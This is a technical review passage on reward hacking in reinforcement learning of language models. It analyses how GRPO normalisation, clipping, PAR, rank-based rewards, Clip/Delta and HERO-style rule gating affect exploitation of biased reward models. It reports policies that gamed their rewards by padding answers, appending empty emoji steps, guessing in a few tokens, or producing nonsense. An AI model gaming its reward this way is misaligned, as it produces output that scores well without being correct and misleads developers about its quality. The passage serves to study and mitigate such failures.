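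Training is more sensitive to rescaling because training aims to raise the average score. Suppose one policy's responses always score 1, while another's score 0 half the time and 2.2 the other half. The second policy has the higher average, 1.1. After a sigmoid is applied to each score, the averages are 0.73 and 0.70, so the first policy's is higher. Rescaling can change what the policy learns even when it doesn't change which of any two responses scores higher.

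### What group normalisation already does

GRPO applies the first two operations in the table automatically. Subtracting the mean removes any error shared by all responses to a prompt but keeps errors that differ between them. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes a shared multiplier. For any positive *a* and any *b*, the scores $a r_i + b$ therefore give the same advantages as $r_i$. A developer who halves every score, or fits one straight-line correction to the whole reward model, changes nothing in GRPO. The balance with the KL penalty also stays the same, because GRPO applies that penalty separately from the advantages.

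Some algorithms, such as Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is $r_i - \bar{r}$ (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026). This choice matters most when the scores in a group are nearly equal. GRPO does divide, so scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 get the same advantages as scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30, even though the smaller differences may be pure noise.

Division does limit the effect of one extreme score. In a group of *G* responses, no normalised advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO resisted reward hacking better than two other algorithms in small models, and attributes this to normalisation diluting extreme rewards, which slows both learning and exploitation. But DAPO, one of the other two, normalises rewards in the same way, and it was much less robust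 than GRPO in models with 2 billion parameters and more robust in models with 8 billion. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

An extreme score also affects the rest of its group. Suppose four solutions deserve 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the reward model gives the last one 20. The advantages become −0.50, −0.62, −0.62 and +1.73, so training discourages the only correct solution. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this a structural weakness of group-relative training. Capping scores at 1 would give both the correct solution and the over-scored one an advantage of +1. Replacing scores with ranks would give the correct solution an advantage of +0.67, but the over-scored one would still get the largest, +2.

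An experiment with image generators shows that normalisation does not stop a policy from exploiting errors that differ between responses. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) used GRPO to train a generator to raise the scores of a fixed judge built into the same model. In all five runs, the judge's score rose while the average score from three independent judges fell. The generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, dropped by 7.6 points. The evidence is indirect for mathematics reward models, because this judge scored how well an image matched its prompt and had no training on checked answers, but the algebra of normalisation is the same in both cases.

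### A ceiling on the four-response example

In the four-response example, the reward model scored correct-plain responses 1.0, correct-padded 1.3, wrong-plain 0 and wrong-padded 1.4. The table shows the best policy's accuracy with the original and transformed scores, for three weights β of the KL penalty. The last two rows compare each response with the reference model's responses, using methods described below.

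| Transformation | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 31% | 0% |
| Clip at 1.2 | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Clip at 1.0 | 76% | 83% | 83% |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 58% | 68% | 11% |
| Rank among reference responses | 60% | 33% | 0% |

A ceiling of 1.2 gives the two kinds of padded response the same score. Tied responses keep their proportions from the reference model, where these two kinds were equally common, so strong optimisation leaves an even mix of right and wrong. A ceiling of 1.0 adds correct-plain responses to the tie, and these were four times as common as either padded kind. Correct responses then outnumber wrong-padded ones by five to one, however small β is. The ceiling stops the policy from scoring higher by writing wrong-padded responses, but it doesn't make the reward model any better at recognising them.

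The ceiling has to be set at the right level. With β at 0.1, a ceiling of 1.35 would give an accuracy of only 42%, because wrong-padded responses would still score highest. A ceiling of 0.1 would give 67%, because the remaining gap between right and wrong-plain responses would be too small to outweigh the KL penalty. A ceiling can also lower accuracy. If wrong-padded responses scored 0.9 instead of 1.4, accuracy would be 98% without a ceiling and 93% with a ceiling of 1.0, because the ceiling would remove the deserved lead of correct-padded responses.

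To choose a ceiling, a developer needs to know the score above which the reward model no longer distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones, and ordinary test data may not reveal it. On HardVerify_Math, responses that AceMath-7B-RM scored at 7 or more were correct more often than those between 5 and 7, which is evidence against a ceiling below 7. But in the failed training run, the mean score passed 40, far outside the range where those tests are informative.

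A single ceiling is also hard to apply to a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. If the scores for one prompt were all 10 points higher, a ceiling of 1 would clip them to the same value, and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt before clipping avoids this problem.

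### How far a bounded reward limits the policy

Bounding the reward gives a general guarantee when training has a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, it is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$. Therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{(r_{\max} - r_{\min})/\beta}$$

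With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, training can make a response at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts can therefore reach at most 2.2%. With β at 0.001, the weight in *DeepSeek-R1*, the limit is $e^{1000}$, which is too high to matter in practice. If the developer updates the reference model between stages, the limit applies to each stage separately. Even with the limit, the highest-scored response always gains the most.

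The guarantee is most useful against rare, extreme errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a few responses with extremely high rewards can make training favour the worse kind of response, even if the better kind scores higher on average. Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct and score 1, while the wrong ones score 0, except for one in a thousand that scores 5. With β at 0.5, the best policy would be correct 24% of the time. Capping scores at 1 would raise that to 88%. In the four-response example, however, the over-scored responses are common from the start and score only slightly too high, so a bound does little unless it creates a tie.

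Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the extreme case, where the distribution of errors is *heavy-tailed*. This means that the chance of a score above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(\text{score} > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

They proved that a policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. It does this by very rarely producing a response whose score is far too high. If the chance of a score above *x* is $1/x^3$, a policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by scoring above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Scoring above a million in one response in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance were $e^{-x}$ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, both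 strategies would require a KL divergence of about 10.

Since nearly all the policy's responses stay the same, their true quality barely changes while the reward climbs. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward for each response prevents this. Squashing only the average reward would not prevent it. They also warn that bounding can distort the goal if extreme values are real, as they are for an agent that trades stocks.

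Their experiments used two early open reward models trained on preferences, and the scores did not look heavy-tailed. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. These results are not direct evidence about AceMath-RM, which had different training and a different task.

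The same work proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. But a reward model with bounded scores can still have errors that depend on quality. In the four-response example, scores range only from 0 to 1.4, so they have no heavy tails, yet accuracy falls because the errors depend on padding. Kwa and colleagues give this kind of dependence as the likely reason earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too far reduced quality.

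### Squashing scores around a reference response

The most thorough comparison of reshaping methods is *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later revised with new experiments. It recommends that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. Its own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score *r* of a response with the scores of *M* reference responses to the same prompt:

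$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that the response beats that reference response. Subtracting the reference score removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score for the same prompt. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where the policy starts. Once a response scores 5 points above the reference, a further point adds only 0.004 to the reward.

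Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on general requests with PPO. The reward model was trained on preferences and ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then compared each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Gemma2-2B's answers before reinforcement learning. The results below are length-corrected win rates after one pass through the data and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

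| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
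| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The policy trained on raw scores had stopped writing useful answers. One such policy answered a request for slides about microchips in aerospace with phrases like "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads".

Clipping failed in this table, but its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling could rise with the scores. The result is therefore not evidence against a fixed ceiling. In separate runs with fixed ceilings, lower ceilings improved the win rate. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from weaker optimisation. Min-max rescaling fits this explanation, because it keeps the order of the scores but shrinks the reward relative to the penalty.

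PAR also weakens optimisation. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds one quarter, so PAR shrinks every gap between scores at least fourfold. In the four-response example, PAR with β at 0.1 gives 68% accuracy, the same as the raw scores with β at 0.5. Lowering β to 0.01 under PAR reduces accuracy to 11%, because wrong, padded responses still get the highest reward.

The limit on probabilities can't explain PAR's success, because the KL weight in these runs was 0.005, which makes the limit a factor of about $10^{87}$. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a second model that PPO trains to predict future reward. Large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to oversized changes in the policy.

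When training continued for a second pass through the data, the win rate fell for the minimum–maximum method but stayed high for PAR. The probability that PAR uses as the reward matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but above that it was a poor guide to quality. PAR's reward levels off in that range, so the policy gains little by pushing it higher. The team suggests stopping training when the reward plateaus, which requires no extra evaluations.

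The team then tested PAR on another set of conversations, with four policies and several training algorithms. With PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed when trained on raw scores, and PAR prevented both collapses. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its raw scores rose. PAR reduced the drop, but the win rate still ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B-Base finished slightly better with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%).

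The effect may also be weaker because GRPO partly undoes the squashing. Suppose four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses them into a range of less than 0.007, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which spreads them out again to advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The raw scores would have given −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The best response gets less reinforcement than it would with raw scores, but the update as a whole does not shrink.

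Fu and colleagues state that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint, and that its main advantage is to make it less critical when training stops. They tested it only on conversation and leave reasoning tasks to later work. Their evidence is therefore indirect for outcome-trained reward models. Their reward models learned from preferences, and the largest gains came with algorithms that use a critic, whereas much recent training on reasoning uses GRPO, which does not.

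### Replacing scores by ranks

Balashankar and colleagues go further and discard the size of the scores. Before training, their method samples *K* responses to each prompt from the reference model. A response's new reward is the share of these it outscores, with a tie counting as half. They call this *calibration*, but the reward measures a response's rank among the reference responses, not its probability of being correct, so a response at the 90th percentile earns 0.9 even if every response to that prompt is wrong.

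The method puts all prompts on the same scale, because the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each prompt. The team scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt, which is why a common scale might matter. With *K* at 100, as in their experiments, there is a 95% probability that the estimated ranks of all responses to a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones.

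Ranking against a fixed set of responses also gives a much tighter limit than bounding alone. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $Z(x) = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, and

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le \frac{1}{\beta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}$$

With rank-based rewards and β at 0.1, training can make a response at most about 10 times as likely, compared with 22,000 times for an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1. Best-of-N has a similar limit, a factor of N. A rare response with a score of 40 gets no more reward than one that barely beats every reference response. But common errors remain in the four-response example, where wrong-padded responses rank highest and make up 10% of the reference model's output. Accuracy there with β at 0.1 is 33%, hardly better than with the raw scores.

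Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on two conversation datasets and one of summaries, using reward models trained on preferences. A larger model from the same family judged the outputs. At the same KL divergence, their method won more comparisons than the alternatives on the conversation datasets and about as many on summaries. It performed about as well as a version of GRPO, which makes sense because GRPO already puts scores from different prompts on a common scale.

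They also report that calibration makes a reward model rely less on spurious features. They added a stock phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the rejected response began with the phrase. The calibrated models were more accurate. But the paper also proves that calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so apart from ties, calibration alone can't make a reward model pick the better response more often. Some other difference between the models or in the measurement probably produced the gain.

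Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, apply ranks within each GRPO group instead. If ρ(*i*) is the rank of response *i*, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho(i) - 1)}{G - 1}$$

They argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of the scores is more reliable than the gaps between them. This is also true of AceMath-RM. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summaries or conversation, using a Skywork reward model. On summaries, the largest policy reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100, when a language-model judge preferred its responses to those of the final GRPO policy 52% of the time.

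These results do not show that ranks prevent reward hacking. The reward model used in training also measured the faster rise in reward, and a win rate of 52% is barely better than even. Part of the faster rise may come from larger updates. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with ranks and 1 with GRPO, and Choi and colleagues note that their policies move away from the reference model faster. Ranking within the current group also lacks the limit described above, because the comparison set changes with the policy. If wrong-padded responses rank first in each new group, each update reinforces them. When the scores in a group differ only by noise, ranks still give the top response an advantage of 2.

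### Clipping the scores of individual steps

More direct evidence comes from an older experiment with reward models trained on checked answers. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. The reward combined a check of the final answer with the sum of a process reward model's step scores. For that model's training data, a step was labelled correct if any of eight continuations sampled from it reached the right answer.

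Every score was positive and the scores were summed, so even a useless step raised the total. The policy learned to add many steps after its solutions, each containing only a single word or an emoji and scoring between about 0.1 and 0.2.

The team closed the loophole in two ways. Their *Clip* method subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and sets anything positive to zero:

$$r_k' = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

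With η at 0.5, a sound step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and an empty one that scores 0.12 gets −0.38. The *Delta* method replaces each step's score with that score minus the next step's, $r_k - r_{k+1}$, and gives the last step no process reward. The differences add up to the first step's score, so extra steps can't raise the total. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set.

| Reward | Accuracy |
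|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final-answer check only | 30.6% |
| Check and outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Check and raw step scores | 11.2% after one pass through the data |
| Check and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two passes, 12.4% after five |
| Check and Clip | 30.3% |
| Check and Delta | 30.7% |
| Check, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Normalisation only delayed the failure, probably because a policy can still gain by adding steps that score above the average. Clip and Delta prevented it by changing how whole solutions ranked. A padded solution scored higher than a concise one when the raw step scores were summed, but lower when the step scores were clipped first. Capping a single score for the whole response, by contrast, can't reverse the order of two solutions.

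The gain over the final-answer check alone was less than one point, but both methods together also helped nearly all the other policies the team tried, which had up to 7 billion parameters. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists Clip and Delta among the remedies for padded solutions, alongside PAR's centred sigmoid.

Clip can penalise only the mistakes that the reward model detects. A wrong step that scores above η earns zero, like a right one, and Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen-PRM-7B detected fewer than a third of wrong steps. The highest possible total is zero, so the single opening sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write would receive the maximum reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the final-answer check discouraged such responses because a correct answer earned 5 points, which an empty response could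 not get.

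## Does tying the scores to a rule-based check remove the bias?

When a reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one, rescaling the scores can't correct the order, but a second source of information can. Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), a method by Tao and colleagues, uses a rule-based verifier to sort responses into passes and fails, and the reward model only ranks responses within each group. If the rule is reliable, a wrong response can't earn more than a right one to the same prompt. The reward model's errors can still affect training when the rule gives several responses the same verdict.

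### How HERO combines the two signals

HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately for responses that fail and responses that pass:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the response fails} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

The minimum and maximum cover only responses with the same verdict, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for easy-to-verify training problems and 0.1 for hard-to-verify or mixed ones. At 0.05, failing responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05.

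HERO then multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight. If *s* is the standard deviation of the raw reward-model scores for that prompt and $\bar s$ is its running average, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,\sigma\big(k(s - \bar s)\big)$$

The values of $w_{\min}$, $w_{\max}$ and *k* are 0.5, 2 and 5 in the main text but 0.4, 3 and 6 in the appendix. With the main-text values, a prompt whose *s* is one point above average gets a weight of 1.99, and one a point below average gets 0.51. Tao and colleagues treat a wide spread of scores as a sign of a difficult, informative prompt, but it can also mean that the reward model has given one response an undeserved extreme score.

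### Who decides when every response fails?

Suppose four responses have reward-model scores of 2, 5, 9 and 12. The table shows what HERO does with these scores, using a range of 0.05, when all four responses fail the rule and when only the last one passes. The advantages assume standard GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
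|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Reward if all four fail | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Advantage if all four fail | −1.31 | −0.53 | +0.53 | +1.31 |
| Reward if only the last passes | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Advantage if only the last passes | −0.69 | −0.59 | −0.45 | +1.73 |

When one response passes and three fail, the rule-based check determines most of the difference in their scores. The reward model makes only small distinctions between the three failing responses, and training makes all of them less likely. *SLIC* (2026), on tuning analogue circuits with small language models, describes the same effect. In groups with both valid and invalid actions, the gap between valid and invalid can account for most of the variation in reward and compress the differences that reflect performance.

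When all four responses fail the check, the reward model alone determines their advantages. Keeping its scores in a narrow band doesn't limit this effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the band's width, so a range of 0.5 would give the same advantages as 0.05. *Multi-Reward Hacking* makes the same point about adding a second reward with a small weight. If no response in a group earns the main reward, standardising the group cancels the small weight, and the second reward has its full effect.

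This derivation may not describe HERO's training. Tao and colleagues say they used GRPO, but they don't state in their method description or lists of settings whether they divided by the standard deviation. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.05 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, so the reward model would have little influence when every response fails.

Each prompt weight multiplies every reward in a group by the same number, so standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. Yet Tao and colleagues report that removing the weights lowered average accuracy on easy-to-verify tests from 62.0% to 60.8%, and accuracy on HardVerify_Math from 73.2% to 69.4%. If they followed their published formula with standard GRPO, the weights had no effect and these differences arose by chance. If the weights did matter, the team may have skipped the division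 or applied the weights to the advantages afterwards. Applying them afterwards would give the reward model two or three times its usual influence on some of the groups where every response fails.

Such groups can be common. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured the share of prompts that a policy failed completely, before training and after one pass through the data. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share fell from 41.7% to 39.3% on MATH and from 79.2% to 77.5% on the harder DAPO-MATH problems. Under HERO with standard scaling, the reward model alone would determine the training signal on all these prompts.

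Non-verifiable tasks have no rule to sort the responses, so every group is in this position. HERO then only rescales the reward model's scores within each group, which keeps their order.

### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B, on 2,000 problems in each setting. They compared HERO with the reward model alone and with the rule alone. The easy-to-verify figures are averages over four benchmarks scored by a rule. The hard-to-verify figures are averages over HardVerify_Math and about 750 textbook questions that Llama 3.3 70B could not solve and whose answers the rule could not verify. For both, a GPT model compared each answer with a reference answer.

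| Training problems | Reward | Qwen, easy to verify | Qwen, hard to verify | OctoThinker, easy to verify | OctoThinker, hard to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 48.2% | 47.1% | 33.3% | 27.0% |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 28.7% |
| Easy to verify | Rule | 58.3% | 57.1% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 40.1% | 32.6% |
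| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% | 35.4% | 30.9% |
| Hard to verify | Rule | 47.4% | 54.2% | 34.6% | 27.8% |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% | 41.0% | 34.6% |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1% | 54.0% | 35.6% | 30.1% |
| Mixed | Rule | 56.1% | 58.9% | 35.4% | 28.2% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% | 40.2% | 33.2% |

HERO has the highest average in every setting, but its lead varies a lot. For the Qwen policy on hard-to-verify tests, HERO led the rule by 9.2 points after training on easy-to-verify problems but by only 2.3 after training on hard-to-verify ones. After hard-to-verify training, it also scored slightly lower on HardVerify_Math (59.0%) than the reward model alone (59.2%). These results fit HERO's reliance on the rule to sort answers. The rule is usually right on easy-to-verify problems, where the reward model adds detail, but it rejects many correct answers on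 hard-to-verify ones, which makes the sorting unreliable.

The OctoThinker results do not follow this pattern, because HERO's lead was largest after hard-to-verify training. They also vary between benchmarks. After easy-to-verify training, HERO scored 28.4% on HardVerify_Math, below both the rule (31.6%) and the reward model (29.6%). Its higher average came from the textbook questions, where it scored 36.7% and the rule scored 28.9%.

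The exact gaps are uncertain. HardVerify_Math has only 250 problems, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about three points. The copying error mentioned earlier is probably in one of the reward model's rows for the Qwen policy, either the one for hard-to-verify training or the one for mixed training. Tao and colleagues also compared several range sizes on the benchmarks, and some of HERO's lead may come from this tuning.

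A language model that checks answers against a reference is a stronger baseline than the rule. Tao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do this and used its verdicts as the only reward for the Qwen policy. After easy-to-verify, hard-to-verify and mixed training, the resulting policies scored 62.5%, 54.5% and 63.3% on hard-to-verify tests, which was 3.8, 2.0 and 0.8 points below HERO. A more tolerant check can therefore provide much of HERO's advantage over the rule without any reward-model score.

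### Where the gains came from

Tao and colleagues ran ablations that changed one part of HERO at a time. These used the Qwen policy and mostly trained it on easy-to-verify data. In several, the hard-to-verify column matches the scores on HardVerify_Math alone.

| Version | Easy to verify | HardVerify_Math |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| HERO with the 72-billion-parameter AceMath-RM | 62.8% | 71.4% |
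| Weighted sum, 10% rule | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, 50% rule | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, 90% rule | 55.9% | 60.4% |

The rule alone scored 58.3% and 61.0%, and adding the reward model's score to it worked about as well. A weighted sum does not guarantee that a passing response beats a failing one. For it to do so in every group, the rule's weight must exceed the reward model's weight multiplied by the range of the reward model's scores (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026, *G3PO*). Tao and colleagues do not specify whether they used raw AceMath-RM scores. If they did, an equal weighting would let a failing response win whenever its AceMath-RM score was more than one point higher than a passing response's.

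The larger reward model brought no clear benefit, although it had been better at choosing among solutions in best-of-8 tests. Tao and colleagues infer that HERO's design matters more than the reward model's size. This result is not evidence that the smaller model's errors had become harmless, because the two versions had similar training data and may share the same biases.

Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the failing responses, where the rule cannot correct the reward model. When Tao and colleagues let the reward model grade only those responses and gave every passing response the same reward, the policy scored 61.4% on easy-to-verify tests and 68.4% on hard-to-verify ones. The comparison scores, apparently from grading only the passing responses, were 59.4% and 62.2%.

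A range of 0.05 worked best on easy-to-verify tasks, while 0.1 or 0.2 helped when many responses failed the rule-based check. Tao and colleagues explain that a wider range gives the policy a richer signal on such problems. With standard scaling, though, the range has no effect in groups where every response fails, so any benefit would have to come from groups where some responses pass and others fail.

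None of these experiments measures how much exploitation remains. One could measure it by tracking the raw reward-model score during a HERO run and checking whether it rises among equally correct responses. HERO's own reward could not show such a rise, because it rescales the scores separately in each group and keeps them within the same bands. Tao and colleagues published the raw scores that showed the collapse in runs using the reward model alone, but did not publish them for HERO.

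### The bias that remains within each verdict

In the earlier example with four kinds of response, a perfect rule would fix accuracy but not the preference for padding. If HERO's bands are the reward, wrong-plain responses earn −0.05, wrong-padded 0.05, correct-plain 0.95 and correct-padded 1.05. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy is correct more than 99.9% of the time, but the share of padded responses rises from 20% to about 40%. With a weight of 0.01, nearly every response is padded. On a prompt that the policy never solves, padding increases just as much among the wrong responses.

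Pronesti and colleagues observed something similar in training. Their method, G3PO, also ranks every passing response above every failing one and uses a process reward model to order responses with the same verdict. It ignores the size of the scores and converts the ranks into advantages between −2 and +2 with Choi and colleagues' formula, except that tied responses share their average rank. They trained policies on MATH for the usual number of steps and then for three times as long. For comparison, they trained a policy with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards.

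| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Reward-model score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO on the sum | Three times | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a constraint like HERO's removes the bias. Under G3PO, the reward model's score kept rising and responses nearly doubled in length, while accuracy fell slightly. The constraint reduced both the exploitation and the loss of accuracy but stopped neither. The mathematics results come from a single run per method, so the difference between a 0.5-point loss and a 1.6-point loss is uncertain, but the growth in length is too large to dismiss as noise.

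The result doesn't transfer exactly to HERO. G3PO used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores steps, and G3PO's ranking gives the reward model more influence than HERO does in groups with both passing and failing responses. If only one response in a group of eight passes, G3PO gives it an advantage of +2. The three best-ranked failing responses get +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, so training reinforces three wrong answers along with the right one. In HERO, with a range of 0.05 and a group of eight, no failing response can have a positive advantage if another response passes.

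G3PO still produced more accurate policies than the alternatives. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 42.1%, compared with 37.4% for the rule alone and 39.5% for the best weighted sum. So putting the rule first can be worthwhile even though some bias remains.

### Limiting the reward model to one kind of group

Agrawal, Liu and Huang studied groups where every response fails. Their method, VeriGate, trains on the rule's verdict alone if some responses pass and others fail, and uses a process reward model only if all fail. In all-fail groups, each step's reward is the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, which GRPO then standardises. They also tried a simpler reward, the product of a solution's step scores. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

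| Reward | AMC | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 15.1% | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.3% |
| Product of step scores only | 3.6% | 31.2% | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Rule, with the product if all fail | 25.3% | 71.0% | 39.6% | 15.5% |
| Summed step scores only | 7.2% | 67.7% | 34.0% | 10.4% |
| VeriGate | 27.7% | 72.1% | 41.6% | 15.5% |

VeriGate used the reward model only on groups where every response failed, which prevented nearly all the damage the reward model did when used alone. The improvement over the rule alone was small except on AMC, where the published percentages imply a test of only 83 problems. On MATH500, VeriGate scored lower than Dr. GRPO, which used no reward model and reached 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate averaged 43.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.0% for the rule.

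The same work compared VeriGate with training on the product alone in a setting where almost every answer was wrong. The table shows average scores from the reward model used in training and from Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, along with the share of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen reward model | Math-Shepherd | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
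| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

Agrawal, Liu and Huang conclude that VeriGate exploited the Qwen reward model less and improved the reasoning. The first conclusion is well supported, because a policy that had learned only to raise its Qwen score would be unlikely to score well on a different reward model. The second relies on Math-Shepherd's scores, since VeriGate's answers were not correct more often. They acknowledge that systematic biases in the reward model can still shape training on prompts where every response fails.

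Like GRPO, VeriGate is provably unaffected by shifts and rescalings common to the whole group. This guarantee doesn't cover errors that favour some solutions over others, and VeriGate may introduce such an error. It sums positive step scores, so a solution with more steps tends to get larger values at its early steps. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained on raw step scores exploited a similar sum by adding empty steps.

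*Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes the opposite restriction. A response that fails the main check earns nothing, whatever its other merits, and the second reward counts only among responses that pass. If *c* and *a* are 1 when a response satisfies the main check and the second reward, respectively, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = c\,\frac{1 + \lambda a}{1 + \lambda}$$

for a positive weight λ. The researchers tested this with a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. They measured how often at least one of four attempts was right. Training Qwen3-4B on correctness alone gave 63.4%. Adding the bonus with 10% of the weight reduced this to 21.3%, because the policy learned to guess in nine tokens. With the restriction, the policy reached 58.1% and wrote answers of 175 tokens instead of 310.

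In HERO, this would mean setting α to zero. Groups in which every response fails would no longer affect the policy, so the reward model couldn't introduce bias through them. However, HERO would also lose the training signal on its hardest prompts, which was a large part of its purpose, and the ranking of failing responses, which provided most of its gains.

### When the rule is wrong

Every method that puts the rule first inherits the rule's mistakes. The two versions of math-verify tested on HardVerify_Math differed widely in how many correct responses they rejected, and Tao and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of which one they used in training. Suppose response 3 in the worked example is correct but the rule rejects it, while response 4 passes. The rule alone would give response 3 an advantage of −0.58, and HERO would give it −0.45. The reward model makes the penalty smaller but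 can't reverse it. If all four responses fail, HERO can reinforce response 3, but it would do the same for a wrong response with the same score.

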